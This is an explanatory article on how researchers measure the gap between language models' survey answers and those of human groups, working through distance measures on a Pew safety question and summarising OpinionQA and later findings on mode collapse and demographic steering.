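# Measuring how far language model answers diverge from human group answers

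## How a model's answers are compared with a group's

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. Since the early 2020s, researchers have asked these models questions that pollsters and psychologists ask people, and compared the answers. Some researchers want to know whose opinions a model tends to express. Others hope to use models in place of human respondents and need to know how well that would work. Both need a number for how far a model's answers are from those of a group of people. There are several ways to compute this number, and they can give very different results on the same data.

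Spelling test answers can be marked right or wrong, but opinions have no answer key, and people disagree on many questions that do have one. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) drew 30 questions from each of nine AI tests, on matters such as irony, dark humour and moral permissibility, and collected 2,685 judgments on them from 117 people. On average, people agreed with a question's single official answer 69.7% of the time. On the test that sorts remarks into supportive and unsupportive ones, they agreed 45% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing a model of a population with the whole spread of that population's answers, since taking a majority vote first discards the disagreement.

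*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compares a model's answers with a human group's on a question from the World Values Survey, an international study of social, political and religious values. The question is "How important is God in your life?", with answers from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% chose 10, and the rest were spread across the scale. Czolgowski and Iyasele put the question 100 times to Bielik-11B, a Polish model, each time giving it a short profile of such a man and asking it to answer as him. About 90% of its answers were 5. The researchers summarized the mismatch as a single figure, 0.365 on a scale from 0 to 1.

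### The general form

To get a figure like that, a researcher takes an item, meaning one question or prompt that both the model and the people receive, and collects answers from both. The researcher then applies an evaluation function f to every answer. This is a rule that turns an answer into a value that people and models can share; for the question about God it just reads off the number. The share of answers that falls on each value is the answer distribution. Write P_M(v | x) for the share of the model's answers to item x that have the value v, and P_G(v | x) for the group's share. Choose a distance d between distributions, compute it on each of the n items, and average the results:

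D = (1/n) Σₓ d( P_M(· | x), P_G(· | x) )

D, the average divergence, goes by many names. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, use the same formula and call the result dissimilarity. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, average over demographic groups as well as questions and call the result distributional alignment, although a smaller number means a better match. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) also has an alignment score, but it divides by the largest possible distance and reverses the scale, so that 1 is a perfect match. Readers therefore need to check whether a higher number in a results table means a better or worse match.

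The evaluation function matters much more when people and models produce text, the setting the idea came from, than when they answer multiple-choice items. In *LEATHER*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2022) wanted to measure how human-like a program's side of a conversation was. They argued that there is no single feature to look at, since the relevant one could be meaning, fluency or variety of words. So they let the researcher pick one or more test functions, each of which scores a dialogue from 0 to 1. A test function can be a sentiment score, the share of questions that ask for clarification, a measure of vocabulary, or a human judge's rating. A human rating is partly random, since another judge might rate the same dialogue differently.

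One example is a guessing game in which one player sees a picture and asks yes-or-no questions to work out which object in it the other player has in mind. Two annotators recorded what percentage of the questions in each dialogue were irrelevant and what percentage were specific, meaning that they attached several modifiers to the nouns. After a revised training method, the program asked fewer irrelevant questions and fewer specific ones. People playing the game also asked fewer specific questions than the program had before, so the average gap to the human dialogues shrank from 30.5 to 26.2 percentage points for irrelevance and from 23.3 to 19.5 for specificity. A divergence of this kind measures how closely a program resembles people, whether or not that resemblance is desirable, and in mathematics, for example, it mostly isn't.

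The choice of items similarly affects the result, because D gives every item the same weight, so topics with more questions count for more. Williams and colleagues used 193 questions from the World Values Survey, leaving out those that were specific to one country or depended on an earlier answer. Of these, 21 concern perceptions of security and 6 concern economic values, so security weighs three and a half times as much as economics in the average, although nobody chose that weighting. Czolgowski and Iyasele base their whole evaluation on a single question, the one about God. They picked it partly because countries differ so much on it, and passed over questions on homosexuality and abortion because models might refuse to answer. Those reasons are sensible, but a model's distance from a public on religion may differ from its distance on other topics.

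A comparison also needs a reference population, the people whose answers the model has to match. In the early work, this was whoever had produced the human dialogues. In *HumBEL*, Sicilia, Gates and Alikhani (2023) narrowed it to people of a given age, to find which age group a model's language skills resemble. Their evaluation function returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish a population taken as a whole, a country or region, and a subgroup, and treat these as different targets even when the figures come from the same questionnaire.

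On the ten-point religion question, the American mean is 6.7 and the Chinese mean is 2.8, with 52% of Chinese respondents choosing 1. A model that keeps answering 5 therefore appears less religious than the average American respondent and more religious than the average Chinese one. Smaller groups allow a more specific comparison, but some have too few respondents. Czolgowski and Iyasele divided respondents by country, sex, age and education into 72 groups, and had to drop nine that had fewer than ten people.

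A group's distribution of answers also doesn't show how certain each person was. An even split can come from two camps who are each quite sure, or from many people who could go either way. Ying and colleagues give the example of the photograph of a dress that some viewers saw in one pair of colours and others in another. Averaged over viewers, the colour looks highly uncertain, but hardly any individual viewer was in doubt. Answers sampled from a single model can reproduce the split even if nothing in the model corresponds to the two camps.

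### Why the distance comes before the average

D is the average of the distances computed separately on each item. Pooling answers across items before comparing them can hide differences between the model and the group. Suppose there are two yes-or-no items. The group says yes 90% of the time on item 1 and 10% of the time on item 2, and the model does the reverse. Pooled over both items, the group and the model each say yes half the time, so their pooled distributions are identical. But the total variation distance, which is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for it to match the group, is 0.8 on each item, so the average divergence is 0.8.

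Pooling answers across items can understate the average total variation distance between the model and the group but never overstate it, because differences of opposite sign cancel when items are combined. A large pooled distance is therefore real evidence of disagreement, but a small one is very weak evidence that the model and the group agree on individual items.

*HumBEL* offers two statistical tests of whether a model matches an age group. One compares results question by question. The other, the mean test, needs only the group's average score, and Sicilia and colleagues intend it for cases where individual results were not kept. They expect the question-by-question test to be preferable in most cases because it uses the information about which questions each side got right. A model can get the same total as a group while knowing different words. This happened when a speech-language pathologist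 gave InstructGPT, a model from 2022, a standard children's exam in which one picks the two words that go together. The model scored the same as a typical six-year-old but made different mistakes, missing easy pairs such as "shirt" and "jacket" and getting hard ones such as "copious" and "teem" right. The exam ends after four wrong answers in a row, on the assumption that anyone who fails the early questions will fail the later ones, but this was false for the model.

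Pooling people causes the same problem as pooling items, because a model that matches a whole public may not match any group within it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% prefer option A and in the other 20% do, but the model, when asked to answer for each group in turn, reverses the percentages. The total variation is 0.6 within each group but zero when the groups are pooled, because both the people and the model are then evenly split.

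Once each group has a distance, a researcher still has to choose how to combine them. The options are to weight the groups by size, weight them equally, or report only the largest distance. Wu and Bodhwani decline to call any of these correct and say the choice should depend on what the researcher is claiming. That seems right. Someone who claims that a model can forecast a referendum has reason to weight by size, while someone who claims that it misrepresents nobody should report the group with the largest distance.

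### Four distances on one item

The distance d has so far been left unspecified. Most of the literature uses one of four distances, and the easiest way to see how they differ is to compute all four on one item. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (Hong, Caldas and Liu, 2025) reprints a Pew Research Center question about how safe people consider their local community to be from crime. The example below uses invented figures for the answers and leaves out the option to refuse.

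| | Very safe (1) | Somewhat safe (2) | Not too safe (3) | Not at all safe (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

The group and the model have the same mean answer, 2.0, but the group is divided and the model nearly always gives the same answer. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.0 for the group and 0.45 for the model. Comparing only the means would miss this difference.

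*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compares language models with the human participants of published experiments in operations management. It reports the gap in means and the gap in standard deviations separately for each experiment. In some conditions, the mismatch came less from a wrong average than from the models' answers clustering on a few values while people's ranged widely. In other experiments, both contributed. Ying and colleagues recommend measuring the distance between whole distributions to catch a model that reproduces the population's average and little else.

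**Total variation distance** is half the sum of the absolute differences in share:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σᵥ |P(v) − Q(v)|

Here the differences are 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. They add up to 1.0, and half of that is 0.5, which means half of the model's answers would have to move to another option to match the group's. The figure is also the largest gap between model and group on any yes-or-no fact about the answer, which is sometimes a more useful way to read it. In this case the fact is whether the answer was "somewhat safe", which is true of 80% of the model's answers and 30% of the group's.

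Total variation (TV) also determines how well an ideal judge could tell the model's answers from the group's. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) starts from this connection to grade machine-written text. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the judge sees an answer from the model or one from the group. A judge who knows both distributions and guesses optimally will be right with probability ½ + ½ TV, which is 75% here and 50%, no better than chance, when total variation is zero.

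**Wasserstein distance** takes into account how far the answers have to move, as well as how many. If the options lie in order, with one step between neighbours, there is a simple formula. Let F_P(k) be the cumulative share, that is, the share of answers at option k or lower. Then, for a scale with K options,

W(P, Q) = Σₖ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, with k running from 1 to K − 1

The group's cumulative shares are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the model's are 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0. The absolute differences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to a W of 0.6. This means an answer has to move 0.6 of a step on average, counting answers that don't move. Researchers usually divide W by K − 1, the length of the scale, to get a figure between 0 and 1, which is 0.2 here.

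The 0.365 for the question about God is normalised in this way. The scale has nine steps from end to end, so answers have to move about 3.3 points on average. Converting normalised figures back to points is useful because 0.2 means 0.6 points on a four-point scale but 1.8 points on a ten-point scale.

**KL divergence**, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, comes from information theory:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

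The Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q is the average, over answers drawn from P, of the logarithm of the answer's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. From the model to the group, with the model as P, the divergence is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.58 nats. From the group to the model, the last term is 0.1 ln(0.1/0), which makes the divergence infinite, because one respondent in ten answered "not at all safe" and the model never does.

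KL divergence is not symmetric, and Hong and colleagues object that swapping the two distributions could change the conclusion about whether a model represents people. KL can also be infinite, and a single infinite item makes the average over all items infinite. Even when it is finite, it depends heavily on how rare a very rare answer is, which is close to the hardest thing to estimate about a model or a group. If the model answers "not at all safe" one time in a hundred, with that share taken from "not too safe", the KL divergence from group to model is 0.65. If it gives that answer one time in ten thousand, the divergence is 1.09. Total variation is 0.5 in both cases.

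**Jensen–Shannon divergence** repairs both defects. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, R = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(Q‖R)

Any answer that the group or the model gives has a share above zero in R, so both KL divergences to R are finite, and swapping P and Q doesn't change their average. In the example, R is (0.25, 0.55, 0.15, 0.05). The KL divergence to R is 0.13 nats from the group and 0.17 nats from the model, so the average is 0.15 nats. The largest possible average is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

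Many papers report the similarly named Jensen–Shannon *distance*, which is the square root of the divergence, and some use logarithms to base 2, which makes the maximum 1. The same two distributions then yield 0.15, 0.22, 0.39 or 0.47, depending on the quantity and the logarithm used. Wu and Bodhwani ask authors to state both. When a paper doesn't, readers can't compare its figures with another paper's.

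| Measure | Value in the example | Possible range | Depends on the order of the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | no |
| Wasserstein | 0.6 (0.2 after dividing by 3) | 0 to 3 (0 to 1) | yes |
| KL, model to group | 0.58 nats | 0 to infinity | no |
| KL, group to model | infinite | 0 to infinity | no |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.15 nats | 0 to 0.69 nats | no |

### Ordered and unordered options

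The last column of the table matters most in choosing between the measures. For example, two new models might both match the same group except on the 40% of answers that were "very safe". The first model moves that 40% to "somewhat safe", and the second moves it to "not at all safe". Total variation is 0.4 for both models, while the Wasserstein distance is 0.4 for the first and 1.2 for the second. Since the options have an order, the Wasserstein distance surely describes the difference better.

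Some questions, such as those about religion or type of housing, have answers with no natural order, so a Wasserstein distance would depend on how the options happened to be listed. Total variation, KL and Jensen–Shannon don't depend on the order of the options. Total variation equals the Wasserstein distance when every option is one step from every other, as Williams and colleagues point out, so the two measures suit a questionnaire with both kinds of question. They use normalised Wasserstein for the ordered questions and total variation for the 18 of their 193 that have no order. *Reward Model Perspectives* also treats the two kinds separately, using Jensen–Shannon distance for the unordered opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, compared models with the American census and chose KL because most census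 questions are unordered. Of the two best-known data sets in the field, OpinionQA came with a Wasserstein measure and GlobalOpinionQA with a Jensen–Shannon one.

Hong and colleagues are more sceptical about Wasserstein distance. They argue that the options of a multiple-choice question are often just categories, with no notion of which are near each other. That is true of many questions, but in the item they reprint, "very safe" is clearly nearer to "somewhat safe" than to "not at all safe". A narrower but stronger objection is that the usual formula treats all steps between options as equal. The step from "somewhat safe" to "not too safe" is arguably bigger than the one from "very safe" to "somewhat safe", because it crosses from feeling safe to feeling unsafe. No one has measured these steps, and researchers use 1, 2, 3, 4 by default.

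The option to refuse has no position on the scale. Before computing anything, Czolgowski and Iyasele remove the people who refused or said they didn't know. This is a common approach, but the distance then describes only the people who gave an answer.

For the OpinionQA questions, *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the normalised Wasserstein distance, the Jensen–Shannon distance, and a composite that weights the two equally. Reporting both distances is useful because a reader can see whether the ranking of models stays the same under each. The composite is harder to defend, because the average of a movement along a scale and the square root of an information measure has no particular meaning.

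None of these numbers shows where a model goes wrong. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a subgroup that divides 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 over three answers and a model that predicts 0.7, 0.3, 0. Total variation is only 0.1. Yet the model has wiped out an opinion that one person in ten holds, and a different model could have the same score while keeping all three opinions alive at slightly wrong frequencies. They suggest reporting, next to the distance, how the model treats the rare answers. In this one respect the awkward behaviour of KL is a virtue: from group to model it is infinite exactly when the model never gives an answer that somebody in the group gave. (All of this takes the shares as exact. With few respondents, or few samples from the model, chance alone produces a gap.)

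Suppose a researcher cares only whether people feel safe, so the evaluation function f merges the first two options of the safety question into "safe" and the last two into "unsafe". The group's answers are then 0.7 safe and 0.3 unsafe, the model's are 0.9 and 0.1, and total variation falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Total variation is 0.3 if f instead separates "very safe" from the other options, and stays at 0.5 if f separates "somewhat safe" from the others. Merging options can never increase total variation, so coarse categories can make a model's answers look closer to the group's, and a score on a yes-or-no version of a question is not comparable with a score on the full scale.

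### Comparing single answers

There is a simpler-looking approach that skips distributions altogether. Take one answer from the model and one from a person, on the same item, note how far apart they are, and average over many such pairs. This is how Sicilia and Alikhani originally defined their measure, which they call test divergence, and *HumBEL* keeps the definition. For an evaluation function h, a random human response D and a random model response D̂ to the same prompt, it is

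TD = E |h(D) − h(D̂)|

where E stands for the average over random draws. It seems to measure the same thing as before. It doesn't, and the safety question shows why. When the model answers 2, its distance from a randomly chosen member of the group is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. When it answers 1 the expected distance is 1.0, and when it answers 3 it is 1.2. Weighted by how often the model gives each answer, the average is 0.86.

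That number can be compared with the score of a model that matches the group perfectly. Such a model scores 1.08 rather than zero, because two people drawn at random from a divided group usually differ, and so will a person and a perfect copy of the group. The narrow model gets a lower, and therefore better, score even though it has the wrong share on all four options. A model that always answers "somewhat safe" scores 0.80, the lowest possible, because always giving the group's median answer minimises the expected difference from a random person. The pairwise measure therefore favours models with too little variety, a failing that studies of language models repeatedly find.

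The size of this problem depends on the item. On a yes-or-no question where a share p of the group says yes and the model says yes with probability q, the expected difference is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If the group is evenly divided, that equals 0.5 whatever the model answers, so the item carries no information about the model. The measure would therefore be close to useless on contested political questions. If everyone in the group gives the same answer, the expected difference equals the share of the model's answers that differ from the group's, which is what the measure should show. *HumBEL* is closer to this second case. Its automated test has about 10,000 vocabulary items with correct answers, chosen by the age at which people typically know the words, and it allows for some disagreement among the humans.

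Related research on digital twins, which are models set up to answer as one particular person, uses the same arithmetic. Comparing single answers makes sense there because the aim is to predict what that person said, and a perfect twin's answers would differ from the person's by zero. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which covers 19 preregistered studies, defines accuracy as 1 minus the average absolute difference divided by the range of the scale. On a seven-point scale, which has a range of 6, a twin that answers 6 when its human answered 5 gets 0.833 (1 − 1/6).

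But when a twin can't predict its human's answer, the safest answer is again the middle of the distribution. On the safety question, a set of twins that all answered "somewhat safe" would have an accuracy of 0.73. A set that reproduced the group's spread exactly, but randomly matched the answers to the wrong people, would have an accuracy of 0.64.

Researchers who study digital twins have added other measures to make up for this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) notes that a model whose predictions drift towards the mean can have a competitive average error while missing the extremes. It therefore reports the error separately for the lowest quarter of the true scores, the middle half and the highest quarter. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) adds a correlation across people, to see whether the twins of people with high scores also score high, and the ratio of the twins' standard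 deviation to the humans'. A ratio of 1 means the spreads match, though the distributions can still differ in shape. The ratio is 0.45 for the model in the safety example.

For comparisons with a group there is a neater repair. The trouble with the figure of 1.08 is that it contains the group's disagreement with itself. So subtract that, and subtract the model's disagreement with itself as well:

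Energy distance = 2 E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

X and X′ are two independent answers from the model, and Y and Y′ are two independent answers from the group. The name "energy distance" comes from an analogy with physics. *Two-Sample Testing with Missing Data via Energy Distance* (2025) describes the subtracted terms as internal energies and the remainder as the excess over what one would expect if both samples had come from the same distribution. In the example, two answers from the model differ by 0.36 on average, so the energy distance is 2 × 0.86 − 0.36 − 1.08 = 0.28. For a model that matches the group, it is 2 × 1.08 − 1.08 − 1.08 = 0.

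| Model's answers to the safety question | Average difference from a random person | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the group | 1.08 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0) | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Always "somewhat safe" | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The subtraction reverses the ranking. It also ensures that the measure is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, as *Estimating Feature-Label Dependence Using Gini Distance Statistics* (2019) sets out. On an ordered scale, the energy distance is closely related to the Wasserstein distance. By an identity that *Neural Generative Distributional Regression* (2026) uses in its proofs, it equals twice the sum of the squared differences between the cumulative shares. For the safety question, those differences were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and 2 × (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) is again 0.28. Because the differences are squared, one large difference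 counts for more than several small ones with the same total, whereas only the total matters in the Wasserstein distance. As with Jensen–Shannon, papers differ on whether to take the square root. *Neural Generative Distributional Regression* writes the quantity as E², so its E would be 0.53 in this example, while *Estimating Feature-Label Dependence Using Gini Distance Statistics* calls the 0.28 itself the energy distance.

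For unordered options, Sicilia and Alikhani define a discrete version in which the difference between two answers is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they are not. This version equals the sum of the squared differences in share, which is 0.36 in the example. Without the subtraction, the measure would be the chance that a model's answer and a person's answer differ. That chance is 0.70 for both the narrow model and a perfect match, so the uncorrected figure could not be used to distinguish them on this item.

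The correction requires at least two people's answers to each item, to estimate how much the group disagrees with itself on that item. Surveys supply hundreds, but collections of human conversations often have only one per prompt, and then a researcher can compute only the average difference between single answers. Sicilia and Alikhani used test divergence to compare the program with people. They kept the energy distance for comparing the program's dialogues at successive stages of training, where they could generate as many as they liked.

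## OpinionQA: comparing models with 60 American demographic groups

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned 15 opinion polls into OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice items, and gave them to language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the models' answers with those of the American public and of 60 demographic groups within it. The models are long out of date, but many later studies of American groups reuse the items, the scoring or both.

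### The polls and the groups

The polls come from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, about 10,000 people whom Pew recruits from randomly chosen home addresses and pays to answer surveys. The 15 polls ran between 2017 and 2021, and each had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. They cover topics including guns, privacy, race, trust in science, family life and economic inequality. Santurkar and colleagues changed the wording as little as they could. Because they gave models each question on its own, they rewrote questions that referred back to an earlier one and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer.

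In the human answer distribution for an item, each option's share is the sum of the weights of the respondents who chose it. Each respondent h has a weight w_h, and the weights add up to 1. Pew supplies the weights because some kinds of people are less likely to join the panel or to answer, so the people of those kinds who do answer have to count for more.

The 60 groups come from 12 attributes: region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status, religion, attendance at religious services, party, income and political ideology. A respondent belongs to one group for each attribute, so the groups overlap. No group combines attributes, so there is no group for women aged 65 and over, for example.

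### From a prompt to a score

Each prompt labels the answer options with letters and ends with the word "Answer:". The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers took the probabilities of the option letters and rescaled them to add up to 1. The paper's example is a question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. For text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, the log probabilities of "a great deal" and "a fair amount" are −0.6 and −0.8, which become 55% and 45% after rescaling. "Not too much" and "not at all" together get about 0.0002%.

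Rescaling hides how much probability the model gave to text that wasn't an option letter at all. The letters held at least 30% of the probability on average, which Santurkar and colleagues consider reasonable, but it means that for some models they may have discarded more than half. There was a further difficulty with rare answers. OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 likeliest tokens and AI21's only the 10 likeliest, so when a letter was missing from the list the researchers filled in the largest probability it could have had. (A later section compares other ways of reading a distribution from a model.)

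To compare two distributions, they number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, and compute the Wasserstein distance W. Their alignment score is

A(P, Q) = (1/n) Σₓ [ 1 − W( P(· | x), Q(· | x) ) / (N − 1) ]

where N is the number of options other than refusal. This is 1 minus the average divergence, with normalised Wasserstein as the distance, so a higher score means a better match. The model in the earlier safety example, whose answers had to move 0.6 of a step on average, has an alignment of 0.8 on that item.

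The numbering assumes that the options have an order, but *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* reports that only about 40% of OpinionQA items have clearly ordered answers. For the other items with more than two options, the score depends on the order in which Pew happened to list the answers.

Hedging answers such as "neither" or "about the same" usually come last in Pew's lists, although they belong in the middle of the scale. Santurkar and colleagues therefore place them at the mean of the other options. If the choices are "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad", the values are 1, 2 and 1.5. The printed formula doesn't account for this change. It divides by N − 1, which is 2 here, but the largest possible distance is now 1. If everyone answered "very good" and the model always answered "very bad", the alignment would be 0.5 instead of 0.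 The mismatch inflates scores on these items for groups and models alike, so it distorts rankings less than absolute scores.

The researchers treat refusals separately because a refusal has no position on the scale. They drop the refusal letter before rescaling, then compute a refusal rate by dividing the probability of that letter by the probability of all the letters. The alignment score ignores refusals, so a model that refused 90% of the time and divided the remaining 10% exactly as the public does would have a perfect alignment of 1. Refusal rates were low, down to 1–2% for models tuned on human feedback, even though their developers had encouraged them to avoid taking sides on contentious issues. These rates are poor evidence of how often a model would refuse in ordinary conversation, where it can decline in words.

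Other researchers include refusals in the comparison. *Effects of Answer Format Variation* counts "Refused" as one more category when calculating Jensen–Shannon distance. When its models answer in free text, this category also includes every reply that matches none of the options, so it isn't quite equivalent to "Refused" in Pew's data. Listing the refusal option first generally moved the models' answers further from people's.

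### Representativeness, steerability and consistency

Santurkar and colleagues build three scores from A. **Representativeness** is the alignment between a group's answers and the model's default answers, which it gives when the prompt contains only the question. The group can be the whole public or one of the 60 demographic groups.

**Steerability** measures how well a model matches a group when the prompt asks it to. There are three such prompts. One shows the model answering an earlier survey question about, for example, its party. One contains a short self-description in free text, and one instructs the model to pretend to be a member of the group. For each item, the researchers keep whichever prompt gives the best match:

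S = (1/n) Σₓ max over the three prompts of [ 1 − W / (N − 1) ]

Using the group's answers to pick the best prompt for each item raises the score even if the prompts give the model no useful information. Suppose that on each item the three prompts yield alignments of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, in random order. Each prompt averages 0.8, but the steerability is 0.9. Someone using the model would have to choose a prompt without knowing the group's answers, and would get 0.8 on average.

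**Consistency** measures whether a model resembles the same group on every topic. The paper sorts the items into 23 broad topics. For one attribute, such as ideology, the score is the share of topics on which the group with the best overall alignment also comes first. Overall alignment counts each topic equally. A model that is closest to liberals overall and on 14 of the 23 topics scores 0.61. The score does not reflect how narrowly a group comes first. It also depends on the number of groups, since one of two sexes will come first by chance far more often than one of 12 religions.

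### What the comparison found in 2023

The paper reports nine models, but its table lists eight; the main text names one of them, davinci, twice. The models had between 350 million and 178 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and the others had further training to follow instructions and suit human preferences.

All 60 groups were closer to the American public than any of the models was. Groups have an advantage over models here because their members are part of the public. If a group makes up a share w of the public, its distance from the public is (1 − w) times its distance from everyone else. Women are about half of the public, so they are about half as far from it as they are from men. But this overlap doesn't account for the finding, because Mormons and Hindus, who are only a percent or two of Americans and get almost no help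 from it, were also closer to the public than any model.

Santurkar and colleagues compared the gap between models and the public with the gaps between pairs of groups on contentious topics. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change, or as agnostics match Orthodox Christians on abortion. The comparison is rough because it uses different items. The models' figure averages over all 1,498 items, while the paper's topic list has 41 on climate and four on abortion.

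Which groups a model's answers most resembled depended on its training. The base models were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models were closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well off, and they matched the public as a whole less well than the base models did. Santurkar and colleagues note that the workers who supplied feedback for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody aged 65 or over. They also warn that this similarity doesn't establish what caused the shift, because OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial models. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, which suggests that tuning doesn't have to produce this shift. Every model was a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

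Later work casts doubt on these group rankings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that the rankings reflect how evenly each group's answers are spread, as the section on the census test discusses. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reports that Boelaert and colleagues (2025) found that the groups a model is biased towards vary arbitrarily between models and topics.

The researchers tried steering with 22 groups on 500 items on which the groups often disagree, and every model except ada, the smallest, moved somewhat closer to most groups. The improvement was about the same for each group, so a model that had matched liberals better than conservatives still did. Because the score uses the best of three prompts, chosen with hindsight, this negative result is stronger than it looks. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) likewise concludes from the later literature that steering narrows the gaps between groups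 but doesn't close them.

Consistency across topics was fairly low. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were liberal on most topics, were closest to conservatives on religion, which had 12 items.

Santurkar and colleagues repeated the analysis with the answer options shuffled, and with two other prompt formats on the 500 contentious items. Alignment fell slightly for every model when the order changed, perhaps because Pew's respondents had seen the options in their natural order. The ranking of models stayed largely the same, as did the groups each model resembled.

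### Collapse onto the most common answer

text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option for most items. For example, more than 99% of its answers about Joe Biden were approving. Its poor representativeness could therefore be because its answers matched opinions that few Americans hold, or because they matched some group's most common answer and left out the members who disagreed.

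To tell these apart, the researchers made a second, "modal" version of each group's distribution by raising every share to the power of 1,000 and rescaling. On the safety question, the group's shares were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the modal version, the second option has about 10⁻¹²⁵ of the first one's share, so effectively everybody answers "very safe". The researchers then compared each model with the real and modal opinions of different ideological groups on contentious topics. Only text-davinci-003's answers came close to the modal views of liberals and moderates. It had picked up these groups' most common answers but lost the disagreement within each group, a result Santurkar and colleagues call a caricature.

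On the safety question, a model that always answers "very safe" has an alignment of 1 with the group's modal opinion and 0.67 with its real one. A model that always answers "somewhat safe" has alignments of 0.67 and 0.73. The choice of version therefore changes which model ranks higher, since the first is closer to the group's most common answer but the second is slightly closer to real people's answers by Wasserstein distance.

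Collapse also occurs in models released after 2022. In *Prompts to Proxies* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash answered each question in one Pew poll 300 times as an average American adult. The entropy of its answers averaged 0.016. Entropy is 0 when every answer is the same, and an even split between two options gives 0.69 or 1, depending on the logarithm's base.

The usual remedy is to ask the model to play many different people. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 100 personas, each with a specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. They took 100 pairs of a persona and a question, and put each question to its persona 50 times. For 57 pairs, all 50 answers were identical. A real person would probably repeat themselves too, so this alone is hardly a fault, but the 100 personas together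 still didn't vary as Americans do. Over 100 OpinionQA items, the total variation distance between their pooled answers and Pew's figures averaged 0.46.

A model from 2026 does no better in a similar test. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6-sol answer five two-option Pew questions as 256 different Americans.

| Question | GPT-6-sol personas choosing the first position | Pew respondents |
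|---|---|---|
| Environmental regulation | 100% | 61% |
| Energy priority | 98% | 68% |
| Abortion | 97% | 61% |
| Size of government | 80% | 49% |
| Energy strategy | 0% | 31% |

With two options, the total variation distance is the percentage-point gap divided by 100, and it averages 0.33. For the older GPT-4.1-mini it was 0.28. Five questions is a small sample, and these answers come from personas, while Santurkar and colleagues' main scores use default answers. But an unlucky choice of questions probably doesn't explain why four of the five results were nearly unanimous.

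Tuning also made the match worse in newer open models. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed three base models and their tuned versions on 59 items from Pew's poll on economic inequality. The models replied in free text, as an unspecified respondent or as a member of one of six groups, and a second model sorted the replies into Pew's categories. The average total variation distance was between 0.25 and 0.27 for the base models and between 0.37 and 0.46 for the tuned ones. A uniform baseline, which gives every option the same probability, scored 0.27, so the base models were barely better than the baseline on this measure. They did better on Wasserstein distance because their errors tended to be close to the right answer.

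The same study supports the charge of caricature. It compared the differences between the six groups' real answers with the differences between the models' imitations of them. Base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size. Tuned models roughly doubled them, so an imitation Democrat and an imitation Republican disagreed about twice as much as real ones.

Training on survey answers can undo some of this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tested four small models on three opinion surveys, and three of the models collapsed on all of them. Further training on people's answers brought the variety of the models' answers closer to the population's, and larger sets of human answers worked better.

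### Later studies of American groups

Researchers still put OpinionQA's questions to current models. *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of what demographic information adds to simulated survey answers, uses 63 of the questions with models including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5. Other recent studies keep the questions but change how the model answers or what counts as a match.

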